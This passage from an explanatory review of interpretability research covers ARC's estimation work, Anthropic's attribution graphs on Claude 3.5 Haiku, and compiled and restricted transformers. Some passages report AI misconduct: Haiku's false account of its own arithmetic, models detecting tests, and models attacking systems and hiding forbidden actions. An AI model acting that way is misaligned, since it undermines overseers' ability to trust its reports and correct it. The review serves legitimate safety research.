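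Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after the ReLU can be calculated without samples as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

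After a ReLU, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, so the method tracks higher-order cumulants to keep its estimates accurate in later layers. The analyst chooses the highest order to track, *K*. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the network gets wider, but the computation grows quickly with *K*.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, provided the number of layers is fixed and the error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

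The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. When an event is rarer than one in *N*, sampling with *N* runs is less accurate than guessing that it never happens. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the method's typical error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. ARC cares most about this application because a catastrophic failure might be too rare to appear in any test.

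These results don't yet help with the 432-parameter network. It is trained, so its weights contain structure that a method designed for random weights would miss. It is also narrow, and cumulant propagation becomes accurate only as networks get wider. Finally, it is recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step and interesting structure is more likely to arise by chance.

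ARC hopes to start from a random network and record the structure that training adds. But according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. The post says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on these estimates for random MLPs, beginning with a warm-up round. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

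The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, AIcrowd reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries compiled with help from a language model, found that leading entries ran the network on inputs spread evenly over the possible directions instead of at random. This is a form of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. Many also made some use of the network's internals by skipping neurons that almost never fired in a trial batch. One team used cumulants from the first nine layers to correct a sampled answer, which lowered the squared error by 17.6%.

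The best purely mechanistic entry in the survey had 77% less error at the last layer than the third-order method from Wu and colleagues. Its error was still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling on the same networks, but the two methods did not use equal compute. By the team's count, the mechanistic estimator used about half a billion operations out of a budget of 272 billion.

The first phase is therefore weak evidence against the matching sampling principle, which concerns equal compute. But it does count against ARC's prediction about which algorithms would win, at least for deep networks at this budget. Known mechanistic methods could not use the remaining compute to improve accuracy, because tracking more cumulants takes far more compute and doesn't reliably help at that depth.

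The second phase closed on 17 October. A contestant wrote on the forum that the organisers would name the winners on 15 November, but they do not appear to have published final results by early December.

### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC also looked for a formal property to replace the undefined word "mechanistic". Sampling's squared error after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over all *N* is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better, keeping the corresponding sum finite. If so, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for any estimator with this property, without having to judge whether it was mechanistic.

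On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. They had found estimators with the property for several problems, but the counterexample shows that such an estimator doesn't always exist. The property was an imperfect substitute anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often has it but is not mechanistic.

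The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues say it slightly lowers their confidence in the principle. But the counterexample does leave ARC without a formal test for mechanistic estimators, so its researchers still have to decide case by case which estimators count as mechanistic.

### Whether an estimate is an explanation

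Most people would want to know what a network's neurons do and how they produce an answer before saying they understood it. An algorithm could estimate the network's accuracy well without showing how the network works. ARC's account of neurons 2 and 4 gives this kind of explanation, even though it doesn't lead to an estimate.

ARC argues in *Competing with sampling* that neural networks generally contain structure too complex for people to understand fully. It instead wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use, even if they are as long and incomprehensible to people as the networks. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

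This is a good reply when someone has a precise question, such as how often a system would cause a catastrophe. The answer is a number, which a readable account of some neurons might not provide. But someone has to define "catastrophe" precisely before an algorithm can estimate its probability. A readable explanation can also reveal things nobody thought to ask about. For example, Redwood's researchers noticed that two heads in the bracket checker also responded to the first bracket.

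ARC values readable ideas about estimation. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for the contest, it offers separate prizes for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem, and says it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models. A person could understand an estimation method well and still be unable to follow the explanation it uses for a particular network.

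Researchers who want readable explanations can still check them with mechanistic estimates. A circuit study can leave out the neurons that are harder to analyze and report a high faithfulness score, because the parts it keeps still run with their original weights. To estimate accuracy from the explanation alone, researchers have to replace those weights with the proposed formulas and account for every approximation.

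## Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is far larger, and nobody has tried to explain all of it. Anthropic's researchers instead studied how the model arrives at one token in response to one prompt. For each prompt, their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside the model affect each other and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku in case studies that range from rhyming poems to medical diagnosis.

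### Building a more readable copy

Anthropic's researchers considered neurons too polysemantic to make good nodes, so they trained a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, using many features that are mostly inactive. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

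Training reduces the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the real MLP layers, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Replacing the MLP layers with this transcoder gives the replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

The replacement is far from perfect. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also developed the method on a smaller, 18-layer model, where the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

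### From the copy to a graph

To study one prompt, the researchers first correct the replacement model's errors by adding whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are unexplained. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original model.

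The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the features are right, because the corrections would cancel the errors of any transcoder, however bad.

Freezing these values makes the effects between features linear. The edge from one feature to another equals the first feature's activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a feature receives 4 from one feature, 2 from another and −1 from an error node, its total input is 5, and it activates if 5 is above its threshold.

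Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the answer, directly or through other nodes. It typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers label the features by hand and group those that play the same role. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms. The researchers grouped these because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They also tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods worked well enough.

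Finally, Lindsey and colleagues test the graph on the original model. They usually set each activation in a group of features to the negative of its normal value, then check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groups before seeing the results, which makes the test fairer. But they usually try the intervention at several layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they keep attention frozen throughout. The procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

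### Adding 36 and 59

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", for example, Haiku answers 95. The graph for this prompt has two main paths to that answer, along with some features of intermediate precision.

| Path | What the features detect in the inputs | How they combine them | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | Add two numbers of about these sizes | The sum is near 92 |
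| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model needs both paths to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The rough estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the result.

The features in the third column work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this intermediate step because a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. The input to a feature for sums of 5, for example, would be one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are made up of the same four amounts as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs have the same total. If both inputs in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too, so the feature would also fire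 for a sum of 4 or 6.

Two-digit addition is unusually easy to study because there are only 10,000 possible prompts. The researchers ran all of them and plotted which ones activated each feature. The plots exposed mistakes in labels based only on ordinary text. For instance, the researchers had thought that the feature for adding 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They point out that labels are probably less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where no one can list every case.

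The interventions support the separation into two paths. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph shows which path a feature belongs to but doesn't reliably predict the answer after an intervention.

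The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This result is better evidence of a general component than the original prompt provides, because the researchers did not choose the feature with citations in mind.

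These findings also bear on the disagreement about whether language models add with a clock algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as heuristics that build on each other, and almost none represents the complete answer until the last layers. They consider the features broadly compatible with Kantamneni and Tegmark's clock account, since a last digit is a position in a cycle of ten. But waves can't describe some important features, such as those for answers that begin with particular digits. The transcoder may also have divided a smoother computation into pieces, because its training rewards representing each input with few features.

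### The model's own explanation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of this procedure.

The proposed explanation is that Haiku learns to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, and separately learns to add by whatever method improves its predictions. The evidence that Haiku uses the two paths is strong, but the evidence that it never carries a digit is weaker because error nodes or attention could hide other steps.

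The steps a model writes out can be misleading in other ways. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary for general readers, describes a harder calculation in which Haiku started from the number it was meant to reach and worked out steps that led there.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found that Haiku plans a rhyming word before it writes the line, but features for the planned word appeared in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

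Reading a graph also takes a few hours for each circuit, according to Anthropic's summary, even when the prompt contains only tens of words. That is much faster than the months spent on the curve detectors, but the result explains only a single answer. The estimate also excludes training the transcoder, which researchers do once for each model.

Error nodes account for some of the failures. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also gave Haiku a request for malware in which the words were misspelled and had scrambled capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not tell what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's training often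 use text unlike anything the transcoder has learned to handle.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph also shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits how the head finds the right word, which earlier work on induction heads had explained. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside that date but did not show how the model identified the correct date. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's team publishes its research, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

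The graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about someone, an analyst may need to know what suppressed the features for declining, which the graph doesn't show. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

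### From one prompt to a general algorithm

Each attribution graph covers one prompt, and a different prompt may activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, even though many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". The problem was worse with larger transcoders, because their features were more specific.

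A general algorithm would have to come from connections that stay the same across prompts. Researchers can calculate how strongly one feature's output feeds another through the residual stream, regardless of the prompt. But millions of features share that stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, even pairs that are never active together. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights.

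Addition was an exception. When the researchers kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense. For instance, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both fed features for answers ending in 5. The resulting picture is closer to an algorithm than the graph for 36 + 59 is, but it depended on the task being small enough to list every sum.

Interference remained a problem in 2026. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even perfect features would interfere with each other, because they would still share a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. They trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. If researchers could identify the interference accurately, they could delete it and read what remained,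 but so far they are testing this on a model far smaller than Haiku.

### Matching outputs by a different route

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs but compute them differently. Suppose an MLP layer outputs *a* + *b*, with one neuron for each number, and *a* and *b* are always equal in the training text. A transcoder could learn a single feature that reads only *a* and outputs 2*a*, which would match the layer's output on all of that text. The penalty on active features favours this wrong mechanism because a faithful one would use two features.

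On an unusual prompt where *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, the layer outputs 3 and the transcoder outputs 6. An error node of −3 would correct the graph's output, but the graph would still show the answer as *a* doubled minus an unexplained 3.

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible real example when they compared two replacements for the 18-layer model on a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other along the chain. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into a few features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal gradually, the simpler graph misrepresents that process.

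Only interventions on the original model can detect such differences. One of the clearest interventions used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggested that Haiku identifies Texas and then finds its capital, while also using a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This swap would not be expected to change the answer to Sacramento if Haiku used only the shortcut.

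More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies grew with each layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than for long chains.

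### Counting characters to the end of a line

In October 2025, Anthropic's researchers published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Its input consists of tokens rather than characters, so it doesn't get these lengths directly.

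The researchers found that Haiku counts the characters in a line by adding up the lengths of its tokens, and represents the running count as a position along a curve in its activations. Each sparse feature is active on one stretch of the curve, which corresponds to a range of counts, and the stretches overlap. Attention heads then rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, which lets the model estimate how many characters are left on the line.

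The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, which makes it simple to decide whether the word fits. If the two quantities are the axes of a chart, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Interventions supported this account, and the researchers also used it to find character sequences that disrupt the model's count.

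This explanation covers a skill across many texts and includes the attention step that ordinary attribution graphs omit. It also shows how a list of features can obscure an algorithm. An analyst who saw one feature that represents about 40 characters and another that represents about 50 might treat them as separate rules, even though both are part of one continuous measurement.

### Circuits made of neurons

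Some researchers avoid a trained replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between a singular and a plural sentence by an estimate of how strongly it affects the choice of verb. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set everything else in the MLP layers to its average.

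About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, measured by the logit difference between the two verbs. Earlier studies had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons together through the last set of weights. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The method calculates the scores on a simplified copy of the model that freezes attention patterns and treats each neuron's response as linear. This copy needs no training and gives the same outputs as the original, and the final tests run on the original. There are no error nodes, because the neurons are the model's actual parts. But because the attention patterns are frozen, the method cannot explain why heads attend where they do.

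The researchers also repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. This suggests the two-step reasoning was not an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder, although the evidence comes from a different model.

Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons. They found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons whose weak activations had been set to zero, both on automated ratings of interpretability and on how well they reproduced the model. The results don't directly conflict, since a small circuit can control a choice between two verbs even if many of its neurons are hard to describe. Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons are readable, and Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues argue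 that most are.

### How much understanding to aim for

The partial success of these methods has sharpened a disagreement about what the field should aim for. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that full reverse engineering is the wrong goal. They compare large models to brains and the weather, whose behaviour emerges from enormous numbers of interacting parts. Meteorologists, for example, predict storms without following individual molecules. A model can take up a terabyte, and any account short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of that detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns across a model's activations, such as one that tracks honesty, and study how these relate to behaviour.

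ARC's difficulty with 432 parameters supports them, though ARC plans to leave long explanations to an algorithm, so they would not need to be compressed for people. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, which has explained many mechanisms without reducing an organism to a short description. The argument from complexity is much stronger against a complete explanation than against a useful explanation of one part.

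Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now favours partial understanding too. Robert Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

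The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear result that stand in for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a proxy task at the end. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often detected that it was being tested. Without needing a complete circuit, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test to see whether it would behave worse.

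The best argument for this approach is that researchers have repeatedly believed explanations that later tests undermined, and a practical task makes it harder for them to fool themselves. But success on a task doesn't establish that an explanation is right. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small that changed the model's behaviour even though it was misleading.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the approach also favors the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes more work than studying its outputs, so if both compete on the same tasks, researchers will continue the projects that score well, whether or not those projects produce understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post adds that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine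 Newton or Darwin trying.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who works on training models with mostly zero weights, makes the case for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms is most valuable when its outward behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, for example when it might be behaving well only to avoid detection. He compares understanding mechanisms to using a debugger instead of printing a few values. Gao also expects future systems to differ considerably from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will carry over to them, which a method tuned to one model's problems may not provide. He thinks the field has made steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously tested.

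This argument is strongest for the dangers that are hardest to test from outside. However, it requires an explanation complete enough to rule out a hidden mechanism, and no one has produced one for a model like Haiku. Cammarata's optimism about neurons shows that some researchers still expected faster progress in late 2026.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Nanda's position. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

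Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it riskier to rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Haiku's account of how it adds numbers had already shown that a model's explanation can be plausible but wrong.

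A monitor that reads activations can be useful without explaining every step, if its warnings are reliable. Finding the cause of an incident is harder, because the cause may lie in an attention pattern or an error node that the available tools can't explain.

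## Networks compiled from known programs

Researchers can check whether an explanation of a network is correct if they chose the network's algorithm in advance, for example by writing a program and translating it into weights. They can't do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nobody knows the true algorithm behind anything it does. Researchers can also train networks under restrictions that keep them readable.

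### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. An elementwise operation in RASP changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation determines which positions each position attends to, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions, so together they correspond to an attention head.

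*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformers. The paper's main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

| Line of the program | Part of the network | Result for the input x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | First MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
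| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Attention pattern of the head in the second attention layer | Each position attends to itself and all earlier ones |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | What the same head copies | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the third position, the head attends equally to x, a and c, so it averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The architecture has to begin with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer, so the network also has one of each that does nothing.

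To compile a program, Tracr makes a graph of its operations and works out which values each variable can take. It builds an attention or MLP block for each operation from hand-designed parts, and arranges the blocks in layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Tracr then writes out the weight matrices.

Some operations need both an attention head and an MLP layer. To sort a list of distinct numbers, a program has to count how many are smaller than each one, but attention can only average. The compiled head therefore attends equally to the smaller numbers and to a start token, and copies a 1 from the start token and a 0 from everything else. If there are three smaller numbers, the average is 1/4, and the next MLP layer converts this to 3.

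### Using the program as an answer key

Someone testing a circuit-finding method can run it on a compiled network and count the true edges it finds and the false ones it adds. This avoids ablation-based scores, which varied so much for the indirect object circuit. ACDC's developers tested it this way on Tracr networks.

However, compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no superposition, and each variable lines up with particular axes of the residual stream. A search method could rely on this tidiness and then fail on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

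They also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compressing projection, to match the original network's output at every layer. The 14-dimensional example worked about as well with six dimensions. A compressed sorting network was nearly always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store each number's destination as a single quantity, whereas the program had used a separate dimension for each possible destination. Even this limited training had changed the computation, so the program no longer described it exactly.

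### Training a network around a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new networks to follow known programs. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

The researchers assigned each step of a program to a particular head or MLP layer, then trained the network with three goals. The network had to give the right answers, and its output had to match the program's after each interchange intervention on an assigned part. Its output also had to stay the same when they swapped in any other part's activation from another input. An earlier method lacked the third goal, and parts outside the intended circuit affected the answer.

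The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. Training continued until the networks passed every swap in a validation set, but this is a weaker guarantee than compilation provides. Setting the outputs of parts outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) also affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they also note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. Training only required that swapping the other parts' outputs between inputs leave the answer unchanged, so the network may still depend on the constant amount those parts contribute.

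They compared five search methods on 16 of the networks by how well each separated true edges from false ones. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison based on circuits found by people had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC also beat plain EAP, which did poorly, but the difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant.

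The benchmark may underrate some of these methods. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because of the training, and both EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients. A method that fails on the benchmark probably still shouldn't be trusted on a language model. But each network performs only one task, so a method that succeeds on the benchmark could also fail on a language model.

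### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A search can find a good circuit and still discard it if the score used to compare candidates is wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how often this happens on 14 tasks. Ten come from InterpBench, where the reference circuit is known by construction, and the other four use reference circuits that people found. Three of those four circuits are in GPT-2 small and handle indirect objects, acronyms and year comparisons. The fourth completes Python documentation in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers.

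Geng and colleagues compare pairs of circuits of the same size on two measures. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts. Answer agreement is how often the circuit's answer matches the full model's on 100 other prompts when everything outside the circuit takes values from other inputs. For comparing years, any valid answer counts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower answer agreement.

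They first altered the reference circuits by exchanging some of their parts for parts outside. With replacement values from other inputs for both measures, faithfulness misranked 4–8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four human-found tasks and 1–16% on the InterpBench tasks. They then compared circuits that automated searches had found:

| Search method | Pairs misranked, human-found tasks | Average loss in agreement (percentage points) | Pairs misranked, InterpBench tasks | Average loss in agreement (percentage points) |
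|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 2.0 | 16.2% | 0.1 |

Most of these losses are small. The researchers ran each test prompt with three sets of replacement values, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three runs out of 300. Some of these losses could easily be due to chance.

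Faithfulness and answer agreement can also disagree, because one compares probabilities and the other compares only the top answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 51% is more faithful than one that gives "Mary" 99%, but only the 99% circuit gives the same answer as the full model, and it isn't obvious which circuit is worse.

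The results with zero ablation are harder to dismiss. On the year task, faithfulness measured this way misranked 53% of pairs of altered circuits, and the circuits it ranked higher had answer agreement 26 points lower on average. On one InterpBench task, it ranked an altered circuit above the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits had answer agreement 61 points lower on average. The choice of replacement values can therefore lead an analyst to reject even a circuit known by construction.

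Geng and colleagues think this happens because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full model, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. For 96 pairs, they found a combination that made the other circuit score higher on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. This supports their explanation, but the restored signals may have given a circuit information it could not compute itself.

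The study does not show how often faithfulness scores favor the wrong mechanism, because agreement with the full model's answers doesn't identify the right one either. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the built-in circuit did. The EAP-IG circuits may have included the edges that mattered, since the researchers had converted each built-in circuit to a form that keeps every outgoing connection of its parts, and many of those connections may be unnecessary. The documentation circuit, which was found by humans, also did badly, giving the full model's answer only 34% of the time.

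### Transformers that convert to code

Tracr converts a program into a network. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead train a restricted transformer on examples and then convert it into a Python program.

The residual stream of a Transformer Program consists of separate named variables. Each ordinary attention head reads selected variables, follows a rule such as "if this token is *a*, find a position whose previous token was *a*", and copies a value from one matching position. Other heads count matches, and each MLP layer acts as a lookup table. Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, such as which variables a head reads, in small steps, so each choice starts as a mixture of options that training gradually sharpens until one remains.

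The Python code does exactly what the final network does, so an analyst can step through it with an ordinary debugger. The code may still be hard to follow. One program for sorting short lists had about 300 lines and relied on many rules of thumb. For instance, one head looked for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling the later ones.

The restrictions also reduce performance on most tasks. Transformer Programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven simple tasks with short inputs, but in the hardest setting they were over 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers. They outperformed an ordinary transformer at finding names in news sentences, scoring 76.1 to its 70.5 on a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. This was the most realistic test, with sentences of up to 32 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Friedman and colleagues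 mostly blame the training method for the lower accuracy on other tasks, because they could often write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that some of these accuracies were misleading because they counted individual symbols rather than whole answers. A program for adding numbers of up to two digits got 75% of symbols right but only 2.7% of whole answers. Changes to the training, including a different mix of number lengths, raised whole-answer accuracy to 76%. Converting a network to code before its choices are fully sharpened can also greatly reduce its accuracy. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the code extracted from it got only 14.2%.

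Readable code helped explain some mistakes. One program was meant to count how often each symbol appeared in a list. It was right on every sampled test but output 6 for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no symbol appeared seven times in any training example. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible lists in the range they checked.

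This kind of understanding was much harder to get for longer programs. Two programs that rank symbols by frequency each have 96 attention and MLP parts and over 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes but not the whole algorithm. Their implementation of a 2025 successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs, got 65% of symbols right on the ranking task, compared with 82% for the original method.

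### Softmax linear units

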